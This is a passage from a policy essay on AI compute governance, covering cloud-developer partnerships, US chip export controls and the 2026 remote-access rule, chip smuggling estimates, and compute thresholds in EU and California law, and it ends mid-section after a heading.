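The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began studying these partnerships in January 2024 and published a staff report a year later, covering Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff found that the cloud companies had received a share of the developers' equity or revenue and some rights to be consulted, and that the developers had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. They warned that the partnerships could make it costly for the developers to change supplier, restrict other developers'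 access to chips and engineers, and give the cloud companies confidential information about a competitor. The report didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. Its main weakness as a basis for action is that it describes what the contracts allow but doesn't show that they have harmed competition. Without the cloud companies' investment, there might also have been fewer independent developers.

Merger review can miss deals that don't look like mergers. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a developer in which it had invested, and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Korinek and Vipra call such deals "acquisitions-by-proxy." They want stronger powers to block takeovers in advance, because a buyer can absorb a company's secrets before a court undoes the purchase. But if frontier training has become too expensive for a small developer, blocking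 its sale may only lead it to close.

In 2024, the US Justice Department was reportedly investigating Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a start-up that helps customers use their chips more efficiently. Korinek and Vipra describe the department's concerns as how Nvidia allocates scarce chips and the position of CUDA. Nvidia completed the purchase that December, and the wider investigation had not led to a lawsuit by the end of 2025. Nvidia can argue that its share reflects better products. Forcing it to charge less also wouldn't create more chips. In the bidding example, cloud companies would pay less for chips that they could still rent out for $10, so the savings would go to them rather than to developers. Making it easier to run CUDA software on other companies' chips would probably help more, since it would add to the usable supply.

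Some critics want to separate cloud companies from model development. The Justice Department sought a partial separation in November 2024, when it asked the court in its Google search monopoly case to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. It withdrew the request in March 2025, saying that a forced sale could have unintended consequences. Separation would remove a cloud company's reason to favour its own models when chips are short. But an integrated company can be cheaper for customers, because it adds one profit margin where separate companies would each add their own. Google is also one of Nvidia's strongest competitors in chips, partly because its own AI laboratory is a large and certain customer.

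A milder option is an access duty, which would require companies to serve competitors on the same terms as their own businesses. Korinek and Vipra take the idea from American public utility law, which bars electricity companies from giving some customers unreasonable advantages. The EU's Digital Markets Act already restricts how dominant platforms treat competitors, and in November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether to apply it to Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has also required cloud providers to make switching easier.

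These duties work best when there is spare capacity. If ten developers want 2,000 chips in total and only 1,000 exist, equal treatment still leaves half the demand unmet, and somebody has to decide who waits. A regulator could require owners to share chips in proportion to demand, but this would give developers a reason to exaggerate their needs.

Korinek and Vipra also suggest requiring developers to share research results so that newcomers can catch up. In the bidding example, if the developer with a $5 advantage has to disclose its method while chips remain scarce, all ten developers can get $10 from a chip-hour, and they bid the rental price up from $5 to $10. The more efficient method still produces more from the same chips, but the developer's former profit goes to the chip owners. In Xu and colleagues' model, a developer that can no longer keep customers after disclosing more has less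 reason to offer them a low price at the start, and a full-openness rule can leave everyone worse off overall.

Governments can also provide computing power themselves. The US National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in January 2024, gives researchers time on public and donated commercial machines. Korinek and Vipra hope that programmes like this will keep more researchers at universities. The EU supports "AI factories", which give companies and researchers access to public supercomputers. In 2025 the Commission proposed up to five much larger sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If each chip were as powerful as Nvidia's GB200, the five sites would provide as much computing power as about 1.3 million H100s, roughly three-quarters of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

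Public compute on that scale could support a serious competitor if most of it went to one developer, but Europe plans to share it among many users. A government that buys chips during a shortage also bids against other buyers, which raises the price and sends public money to the same suppliers. Buying public compute can still be worthwhile for research that no company would fund.

Subsidies for using AI models have a related problem. In Xu and colleagues' model, a developer can respond to a subsidy by raising its fee by more than the subsidy, so the customer pays more than before. But a small subsidy can benefit everyone in the model, depending on how strongly experience ties customers to the developer.

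## Export controls on chips and on access to them

Competition authorities worry about supply chains in which several steps each depend on one dominant company. But if those companies have to obey a government, it can use them to hold back a rival country by cutting off its supply. The United States has used AI chips in this way since October 2022, and in November 2026 it extended its restrictions to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

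### From a chokepoint to leverage

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained the general mechanism in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). International networks for payments, data and goods tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by linking to the points that already have the most connections. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

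One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian company through which banks around the world send each other payment messages. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace money going to terrorists. In 2012, under European and American pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, which made it much harder for Iran to get paid for its oil.

Farrell and Newman add that a state needs legal authority over the companies that run the hub, and institutions capable of using that authority. They also expect the targets to look for ways around the hub. Using a chokepoint can therefore reduce a state's leverage, because each use gives other countries another reason to find a different supplier.

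Most of the key companies in the AI chip supply chain are outside the United States. ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, and SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean. Nvidia is American, as are several makers of chip design software and factory equipment. To extend its control from these American companies to the whole chain, the United States relies on rules that apply to goods made abroad.

### How American rules reach foreign factories

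The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. They cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. BIS can control a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships to Malaysia, even if it never enters the United States, through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, American controls can apply to a foreign-made item if American technology or software was used directly to make it, or if the factory depends on equipment that came from such technology, as nearly every advanced chip factory does. In 2020 the United States used a version of this rule to stop TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei.

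If TSMC ignored an American rule about a sale between Taiwan and China, BIS could bar American companies from supplying it with machines, parts and software, and its factories would soon have trouble running. The United States therefore has leverage over the foreign hubs because of the inputs they buy from American companies.

BIS has widened this reach several times. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes a December 2024 rule that extended controls to more foreign-made items and to high-bandwidth memory. In January 2025, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule for AI chips to every destination, and kept that scope in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

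### The rules from 2022 to early 2026

The first controls, issued on 7 October 2022, covered advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, and equipment for making them (BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023)). BIS wanted to limit what China could buy and what it could manufacture. Under the original criteria, a chip needed a licence if it exceeded limits on both its speed and the rate at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which was as fast as the H100 at most calculations but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek used the H800 for V3. BIS changed the criteria in October 2023, and the H800 then needed a licence too.

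In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions for 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Taiwan and much of western Europe. Most other countries would each have been capped at 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) through 2027, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* converts to roughly 50,000 high-end chips. BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying the trillions of operations it can do per second by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is around 15,800. A government that gave the right security assurances could have doubled its country's cap.

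The same rule would also have controlled trained models. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* explains that exporting the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 or more operations would have required a licence, which BIS would have refused by default outside the listed countries. BIS also claimed authority over weights produced abroad. If a company trained a model in a foreign data centre full of controlled chips, BIS treated those chips as a major component of a "plant" and the weights as the plant's product.

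BIS exempted open-weight models, along with any closed model less powerful than the best open one. This was sensible, since there is little point in restricting a model when anyone can download a better one. But the exemption would have made the control on any particular closed model short-lived. Open-weight models trail closed ones by about four to ten months, so if officials had judged power by test results, most closed models would have dropped out of the control within a year. Chips do not drop out of controls in this way, although they become less valuable as newer ones arrive.

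Nobody ever had to comply with the rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The rescission also removed the control on weights, so the only American attempt to put export controls on closed weights, as on chips, was never tested.

The next change relaxed the controls. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China and that the American government would take 25 percent of the proceeds. The resulting rule, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, let officials consider licences case by case for chips that score below 21,000 TPP and stay under a limit on memory speed. The H200, which has about the same TPP as the H100 but more memory, qualifies, while Nvidia's B200 and B300 are too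 powerful.

The Federal Register lists several conditions for sales to China. Sellers must certify that these sales won't delay orders from American customers. Their shipments of a product, such as Nvidia's H200, to China and Macau can't exceed half of what they have shipped for use in the United States. Buyers must also check who uses the chips remotely.

These rules created odd incentives. If a Chinese company applied for H200s to use in China, officials would consider the application on its merits. If it wanted them for its own data centre in Malaysia, officials would presume that they should refuse. But it could rent far more powerful B300s in somebody else's data centre there without a licence.

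### Why renting escaped the controls

In January 2009, BIS told a company in an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export. It repeated this view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The opinion made sense under the usual idea of an export, in which something crosses a border. When a developer in Beijing rents chips in Malaysia, the chips stay there, and the developer sends them code and data and gets back a file of weights.

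A chip's location determines who can seize or unplug it, but not who benefits from it. Like OpenAI and Anthropic, a Chinese developer doesn't need to own chips to train a model. After training, it can copy the weights to China in hours and keep them when the lease on the chips ends. A control that keeps chips out of China but lets Chinese companies rent them elsewhere mostly affects where the training happens and how much it costs.

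Renting gives the United States one advantage, because an American ally can order a data centre on its territory to stop serving a customer, while the US government cannot recall a chip that is already in China. A Chinese developer that rents is easier to observe and to cut off than one that smuggles chips or buys them from Huawei. This advantage matters only if BIS is willing to use it, and until November 2026 BIS had no rule for doing so.

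Chinese companies used this route on a large scale. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix was operating Nvidia chips for Alibaba in the Malaysian state of Johor. Guidance issued on 31 May 2026 left this route open. It confirmed that sales to Chinese-owned companies still needed a licence (BIS, 2026), and Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that this applied everywhere outside the United States. But legitimate data-centre operators could keep using the chips they already had.

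### The rule of November 2026

The new rule took effect on 19 November. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) leaves the old definition of an export largely in place and applies the restriction to the chip. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced AI chip needs a licence if they know it will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. More than 20 countries are on that list, but China matters most here. Officials will decide applications case by case.

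The restriction still applies after a chip is sold. If a data centre buys chips for Japanese customers and later rents them to a Chinese developer, it needs a licence at that point. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier deals "contestable", so operators may challenge them in court.

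"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP at one data centre or across several linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster. Linked data centres share work and data over a network as a single system. About 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each, would reach the threshold, and they draw a little over one megawatt. About 300 of Nvidia's newer GB200s would also reach it.

That limit is low for frontier training but high enough for many smaller jobs. Running at 40 percent of their maximum speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years for a training run of 10^26 operations. Training DeepSeek-V3 would take them about five months, compared with eight weeks on the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used. MiniMax did the reinforcement learning for M1 on 512 H800s, which is below the limit. A Chinese developer could therefore train a base model at home and rent enough chips abroad, without a licence, to teach it to reason.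 It could also rent small blocks of chips in separate data centres to answer customers' questions, since that work needs less communication between chips than training does.

| What a Chinese company wants to do | Did the chips need an American licence before the rule? | Do they now? |
|---|---|---|
| Buy 10,000 H100s for its own data centre in China | Yes | Yes |
| Buy 10,000 H100s for its own data centre in Japan | Yes | Yes |
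| Rent 10,000 H100s in Japan to train a language model | No | Yes |
| Rent 10,000 H100s in Japan to recommend products to shoppers | No | No |
| Rent 500 H100s in Japan | No | No |
| Use 10,000 H100s in the United States | No | No |

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social networks, because it doesn't consider them the same kind of security threat. But the same chips can train a language model, so the data centre has to find out what its customer is running and keep checking. The last row is based on *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, which points out that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, because chips that stay in the country have not been exported. Congress is considering a separate bill on remote access.

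The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS thinks that chips sent there are more likely than usual to end up elsewhere. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. A Malaysian data-centre company now needs a licence for chips that Microsoft can install in Malaysia without one, which gives the American hyperscalers an advantage over local competitors. BIS also warns that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

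Enforcement depends mainly on companies checking their customers. Chip exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories must look for direct and indirect Chinese ownership, so a Singaporean company with a parent in Shanghai counts as Chinese. Factories must also follow BIS's presumption that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless someone shows otherwise. The new rule leaves designers in some countries fewer ways to rebut that presumption. BIS has reason to worry that factories will supply restricted companies indirectly. In 2024, researchers found silicon made by TSMC in a Huawei AI processor, although TSMC was supposed to have stopped supplying Huawei four years earlier. TSMC had apparently made the parts for another customer.

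### How many chips have reached China

Court cases provide the firmest evidence of smuggling. In December 2025, American prosecutors described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. They said workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. One participant had already pleaded guilty. But such cases cover only the smuggling that investigators caught, and $160 million would buy roughly a few thousand chips.

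Larger figures come from journalists and analysts. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mentions reports that Megaspeed, a Chinese company, was involved in $12 billion of deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Based on Epoch AI's power figures, that would be equivalent to one million H100s if the chips were all old, or 1.8 million if they were all GB200s. The higher figure is slightly more than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

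Part of SemiAnalysis's argument rests on public trade statistics. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. A server that travels from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China therefore appears as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's figures and as an import from Taiwan in China's. Chinese statistics show 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwanese statistics do.

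That gap alone proves little because, as Nanos and colleagues acknowledge, trade statistics never match exactly and the category includes ordinary servers, which China may buy freely. They use prices to distinguish these from restricted servers. The servers that China recorded as coming through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs, and the average rose sharply in 2026.

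The price is good evidence that many of these machines were AI servers, but weaker evidence that they were illegal. A server containing H200s licensed by the American government would also be expensive and Taiwanese, though it should normally have passed through the United States for testing. SemiAnalysis believes that re-exports from the United States are the largest source. Licensed and smuggled chips are hardest to tell apart in trade data when they take that route.

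The public figures also account for only part of the total. SemiAnalysis finds at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. At $400,000 per server, that would buy 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips if each server holds eight, and they would draw 0.3 to 0.5 gigawatts. The estimate for the remaining gigawatt or more has to rest on earlier years, other routes and SemiAnalysis's private sources, which outsiders can't check.

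SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in a striking result, because its partly paywalled article promotes the two data products on which its charts are based. But many of the firm's customers are in the chip industry and would notice if its shipment figures were badly wrong. I would be surprised if smuggling amounted to much less than the trade data suggest, but 1.5 gigawatts is an estimate from one interested company.

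### Delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

A week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported in the article that The Business Times carried that two Chinese developers were in difficulty. Z.ai had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion weights. Moonshot, which usually leaves six months between major releases, expected that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it lost all its overseas computing power.

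One source in the article said that GLM-5.5 had already been delayed, partly because American developers had improved their safeguards against distillation. The same source thought the new chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot's longer interval is also a forecast, and it assumes that the company would lose its rented chips under the rule.

The forecast gives a hint of how much Moonshot relies on foreign chips. If the time between releases depended only on computing power, doubling it from six months to twelve would mean Moonshot had lost half its computing power. But some of the six months presumably goes on work that more chips wouldn't speed up. If that work takes three months, the other three would have to grow to nine, which would mean Moonshot had lost two-thirds of its computing power.

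Restricting chips and restricting copying probably work better together than separately. Suppose distillation halves the compute a developer needs to train a model, and half of the developer's chips are abroad. Losing either distillation or the chips abroad would double its training time from six months to 12, and losing both would quadruple it to 24. A developer that loses only the chips abroad can also compensate by distilling more, and one that loses only distillation can compensate by using more chips to generate and test its own training examples.

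Published research gives followers a third way to keep up, and neither restriction covers it. On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. The company says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. If that is true, Z.ai has partly made up for the missing model with a better method. Hwang expected countries to respond the same way when they lost access to hardware.

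Reuters didn't name its sources for any of this. Two of them confirmed that Z.ai had missed its planned date, but only one gave safeguards against distillation as a cause. Readers can't tell whether that person worked on the training run or heard about it from someone else. People close to a Chinese developer may prefer to blame Washington for a delay rather than their own engineering, and may hope that talk of damage will lead to looser rules. Large models are also often late for ordinary reasons. The article is decent evidence that the developers are worried, but it doesn't show how much of the delay American measures caused. Better evidence will come in 2027, when outsiders can see whether the gap between Chinese and American models has widened.

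### Chinese chips

Critics say the controls push China to build its own chip industry, which will eventually leave the United States with no leverage. China does have a strong reason to build one. Huawei designs AI chips, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes them without ASML's most advanced machines by passing each wafer through older ones several times. This is slower and ruins more chips.

In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Even if each had matched an H100, they would have equaled about 1 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Kessler was defending his own agency's policy, and Huawei has had more than a year to expand since then. But the controls also cover factory equipment and high-bandwidth memory, so they slow China's production of its own AI chips as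 well as blocking sales of foreign ones.

Selling China more American chips might not stop it from replacing them with its own. In 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the weaker chips that Nvidia was still allowed to sell in China. This suggests that China wants its own chip industry whatever the United States does, and would use American chips to keep its developers competitive in the meantime. Critics of the controls are probably right that American leverage will not last. Supporters can accept this and still want the controls if they think the next few years matter most.

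### Retaliation through minerals

China has also used chokepoints of its own. On 3 December 2024, the day after the American rule on memory and factory equipment, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Ten days later, China announced sweeping controls on rare earths. The two governments then agreed to suspend their new measures for a year.

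The American suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it until 10 January 2027. Retaliation has therefore led the United States to suspend one of its export rules. But BIS still issued its rule on remote access only days after extending the suspension.

Other countries would need years to start refining these minerals themselves. China also needs years to replace advanced chips, so each side has an incentive to use its leverage before the other finds a substitute. A shortage of minerals would also affect carmakers and arms manufacturers, which need rare earths, so the American government has reasons to compromise that are unrelated to chips.

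### Costs to third countries

The five added countries are among those hurt by a dispute between two others. The day after BIS released the text, Singapore said it was seeking "trusted access" to advanced chips (Digital Journal's *Singapore seeks 'trusted access' to AI chips after new U.S. curbs* (2026)). According to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia has reportedly told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Banks have also paused loans for some data centres, and operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips.

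BIS can answer that it treats countries better when they cooperate. In July 2026, it gave the United Arab Emirates easier access to sensitive American technology, citing the country's commitment to effective export controls (BIS, 2026). BIS kept the licence requirement for advanced chips but added exceptions. Singapore might be able to negotiate something similar.

Even so, a country that builds its data centres around American chips now knows that Washington can change the terms within days. Farrell and Newman's argument implies that some such countries will look for other suppliers. For now they have few options, because Huawei can't make enough chips even for China. The harm to the United States would come later, if Huawei or another manufacturer had chips to spare.

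### Lost sales

Nvidia has lost most of its once large market in China. In October 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company's share of advanced AI chips there had fallen from 95 percent to zero. The remote-access rule also threatens sales to data centres outside China that serve Chinese customers. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Opponents of the controls also argue that American companies will have less money for research, and that Chinese engineers will stop learning to use Nvidia's software.

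A lost sale costs a chipmaker less if someone else wants the chip. For most of 2026, buyers waited months for delivery, so a chip that couldn't go to a Chinese customer could go to an American one at a similar price. Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than doubled in a year even though it sold little in China. The same is probably true of some of the $12.58 billion, since Asian data centres are already looking for American tenants.

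That reply gets weaker as supply catches up with demand. If chips start to go unsold, each customer the controls exclude will be a lost sale for Nvidia, and the company will have a stronger case for loosening them. Chips would also be cheaper, including for smugglers, and there would be more of them to track. Nvidia loses Chinese software developers whether or not chips are scarce, and engineers who learn to program Huawei's chips may not come back to Nvidia's, even if American rules one day allow it.

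## Regulating developers through their computing power

Export controls are meant to keep chips away from foreign developers. A domestic regulator usually has a different aim, because the developers it supervises already have chips and may lawfully use them. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute can give such a regulator three capacities: visibility (knowing who is building what), allocation (influencing who gets resources and for which purposes), and enforcement (stopping a developer that breaks the rules).

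### Finding out who is training what

A compute threshold is the simplest source of visibility. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a rule that compares a quantity, such as the FLOP in a training run, with a fixed value. Developers above the value get more scrutiny than those below it.

A developer can work out before training whether a run will exceed a regulatory threshold. Suppose it plans to run 20,000 H100s for 90 days at 40 percent of their maximum speed. Each chip then does about 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, so the run takes roughly 6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below California's of 10^26.

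Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk." Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can contest the presumption. It must also test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. These duties began in August 2025 for new models, while developers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover.

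California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers that use more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. The law doesn't let the state block a release. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

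The United States has no federal equivalent. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

All these rules depend heavily on what developers report about themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that no regime has an independent technical way to check that the reported figures are accurate or that developers have disclosed every run.

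Cloud companies could provide a partial check, since they already count chip-hours to bill for them. A cloud company would confirm who each customer is and who owns it, convert the customer's chip-hours into FLOP, and report any customer above a set amount. The Biden order also required reports on clusters with fast networking that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second. That is about 100,000 H100s, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a month at 40 percent of maximum speed.

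BIS, the export control agency, proposed a rule on identity checks for foreign cloud customers in January 2024, but had not finalised it when Trump revoked the order. The export rule of November 2026 now requires data centres to check for Chinese ownership. Those checks help officials enforce chip licences but give them little information about American developers.

Customer checks have two gaps. A developer could split a project among four cloud companies, each of which would see only a quarter of it, so someone would have to combine their reports. Google also trains its models on its own chips, so it would have to report on itself. Sastry and colleagues add that a regulator holding records of every large run would be an attractive target for spies.

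A chip registry would track the hardware. The manufacturer would give each AI chip an identifier that is hard to forge, and sellers and resellers would record every transfer. Inspectors could visit a data centre and compare its chips with the records. TSMC packages about 90 percent of AI chips, so its records would cover most new supply. But the registry would start with large gaps, because manufacturers had already sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

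Inspectors could check the locations of some chips remotely. A server in Singapore sends a chip a message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A reply from Beijing would take at least 45 milliseconds. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software for locating its chips.

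None of this reveals what a chip is doing. Sastry and colleagues suggest using network traffic to distinguish training from serving customers, because a cluster that serves customers needs a constant internet connection and one that trains a model usually doesn't. Reinforcement learning probably makes the two harder to tell apart, since much of the training consists of generating answers.

### Steering chips towards preferred uses

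Governments already give researchers some compute through public programmes. An agency buys or borrows chip time, invites applications, and gives the time to the projects it considers most valuable. Sastry and colleagues want such programmes to favour technologies that reduce risk. If AI will make cyberattacks easier, for example, a government could subsidise chip time for defenders before attackers get equally good tools.

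It is easier to control who uses chips than who uses ideas, because attackers can read a published defensive method but can't use chip time allocated to a hospital's security team.

Governments could also give defenders money. As Sastry and colleagues acknowledge, many economists prefer cash to help in kind, because recipients know best what they lack. A security team with enough chips may need another engineer. Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI directs officials to identify grant money for finding software vulnerabilities with AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Cash is less useful during a shortage, when a small buyer may be unable to find chips at the going rate.

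### Enforcing rules inside the chip

The most ambitious proposals would have the chip enforce the rules. In one version, the manufacturer builds in a secure counter that accepts only licences signed by the regulator. The owner applies for a licence covering a certain number of operations, and the chip slows down or stops when it has used them up. An H100 at full speed does about 2.6 × 10^21 operations a month, so a training run of 10^26 operations would use up nearly 39,000 licences of that size. The regulator could hardly overlook that many, but it would still have to work out that the chips were all training one model.

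A related idea, multiparty control, would require several parties to approve a large training run, so that neither the developer nor the government could start one alone. Sastry and colleagues also discuss limiting how fast chips can exchange data, which would make it inefficient to combine many of them. Nvidia's H800, an early test of this approach, had slower links, yet DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of them. A limit would therefore have to be much stricter to prevent large training runs.

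Anyone who stole the regulator's key might be able to shut down data centres, and an owner with physical possession of a chip has plenty of time to tamper with it. Existing chips would also lack the feature, but this problem could shrink quickly. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. If it kept growing at that rate and every new chip had the feature, the old chips would provide a third of the total after one year and a ninth after two.

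| Instrument | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Training-compute thresholds | Law in the EU and California |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | General American rule proposed in 2024; narrower checks required by export rules |
| Chip registry | Proposal |
| Remote location checks | Optional software from Nvidia |
| Monitoring what chips are running | Research |
| Public compute for chosen uses | Working programmes, some of them pilots |
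| Licences or limits built into chips | Proposals |

### How a fixed threshold loses its meaning

A threshold in FLOP measures the computation that goes into a model, while the public cares about what the model can do. As methods improve, the same capability takes less computation. If a capability takes C₀ operations today and methods improve by a factor of g a year, it will take C₀/g^t operations after t years and will drop below a threshold of T operations after ln(C₀/T)/ln g years.

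Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in 2026 in a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and methods improve threefold a year, as assumed earlier.

| Year | FLOP needed for the same ability | Covered in California? | Covered in the EU? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 2027 | 6.7 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2028 | 2.2 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2029 | 7.4 × 10^24 | No | No |

California's threshold would stop covering the ability after less than eight months, and the EU's after 2.7 years. Gundlach and colleagues calculated a slower rate of 2.1-fold a year, which would lengthen these periods to 11 months and four years.

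*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that the European Commission can revise its computing-power thresholds without the full approval of the European Parliament. In California, a state department will recommend changes each year from 2027, but legislators have to pass them.

The harder question is whether to lower or raise the computing threshold over time. To keep covering models with the same abilities, a regulator would have to divide the threshold by three each year, which would bring in ever smaller developers. To keep covering only the leading developers, it would have to raise the threshold as fast as their training runs grow. If they grow 4.1-fold a year, the second threshold would be about 23,000 times the first after four years. A legislature therefore has to decide whether it is worried about a particular danger or about whatever the most advanced models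 turn out to do.

Distillation weakens compute thresholds further, because the total for a model trained on another model's outputs doesn't include the compute used to train that other model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 is above the EU's threshold but below California's, and that Kimi K2.5, which scored almost as well, is below both.

The EU counts compute used to generate synthetic training data, but this adds little to the total. Running a model takes about two operations per active weight for each token. If each of the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba's affiliates produced 2,000 tokens on a model with 100 billion active weights, generating the answers took 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1 percent of the EU's threshold.

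Reinforcement learning can also make a model much more capable with few operations. MiniMax trained M1 this way for three weeks, using about 4 × 10^23 FLOP if the chips ran at 40 percent of their maximum speed. Both laws count such training, but a developer just below a threshold could repeat a run of that size many times without crossing it.

*Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing regime bases its duties on training compute and none on inference, the compute used when a model runs. Suppose a model with 100 billion active weights normally answers a question in 1,000 tokens. If it makes 1,000 attempts instead, each ten times as long, it uses 10,000 times as much compute. For one hard question, this takes one H100 about an hour and a half, which is little computing for finding a serious flaw in somebody's software. The paper lists extra inference among four ways to reach frontier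 capability below a threshold. The others are fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding an already trained model.

### A first filter

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher then at Cohere, made the best-known case against thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, and that small new models often outperform much larger old ones. She also doubted that anyone could predict which abilities would appear at a given scale. If governments do use thresholds, she wanted them to adjust the thresholds over time and combine them with other measures of risk.

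Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accepted much of this in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), but defended thresholds as a first filter. Compute rises with general capability and costs little to measure, and a regulator can estimate it before a model exists. They think officials should use compute to choose which models to examine more closely, then use tests of those models to decide what the developer has to do. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that such a filter burdens few companies, because only a handful can afford frontier training runs, and that each of them does only one or two a year.

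The filter argument works well for harmless models above the threshold, whose developers lose some time on unnecessary tests. It is much weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody tests them. Still, new abilities usually appear first in the leading developers' models, so a regulator that tests those gets some warning, perhaps several months, of what cheaper models will be able to do.

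Setting a compute threshold at the wrong level does much more harm if crossing it is illegal. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which would prohibit training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the lowest limit would have prohibited it, while the highest would have allowed every known training run through the end of 2025. The strictest proposal would also license or monitor clusters of 16 H100s, which fit in two servers.

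### Regulating by capability or by company

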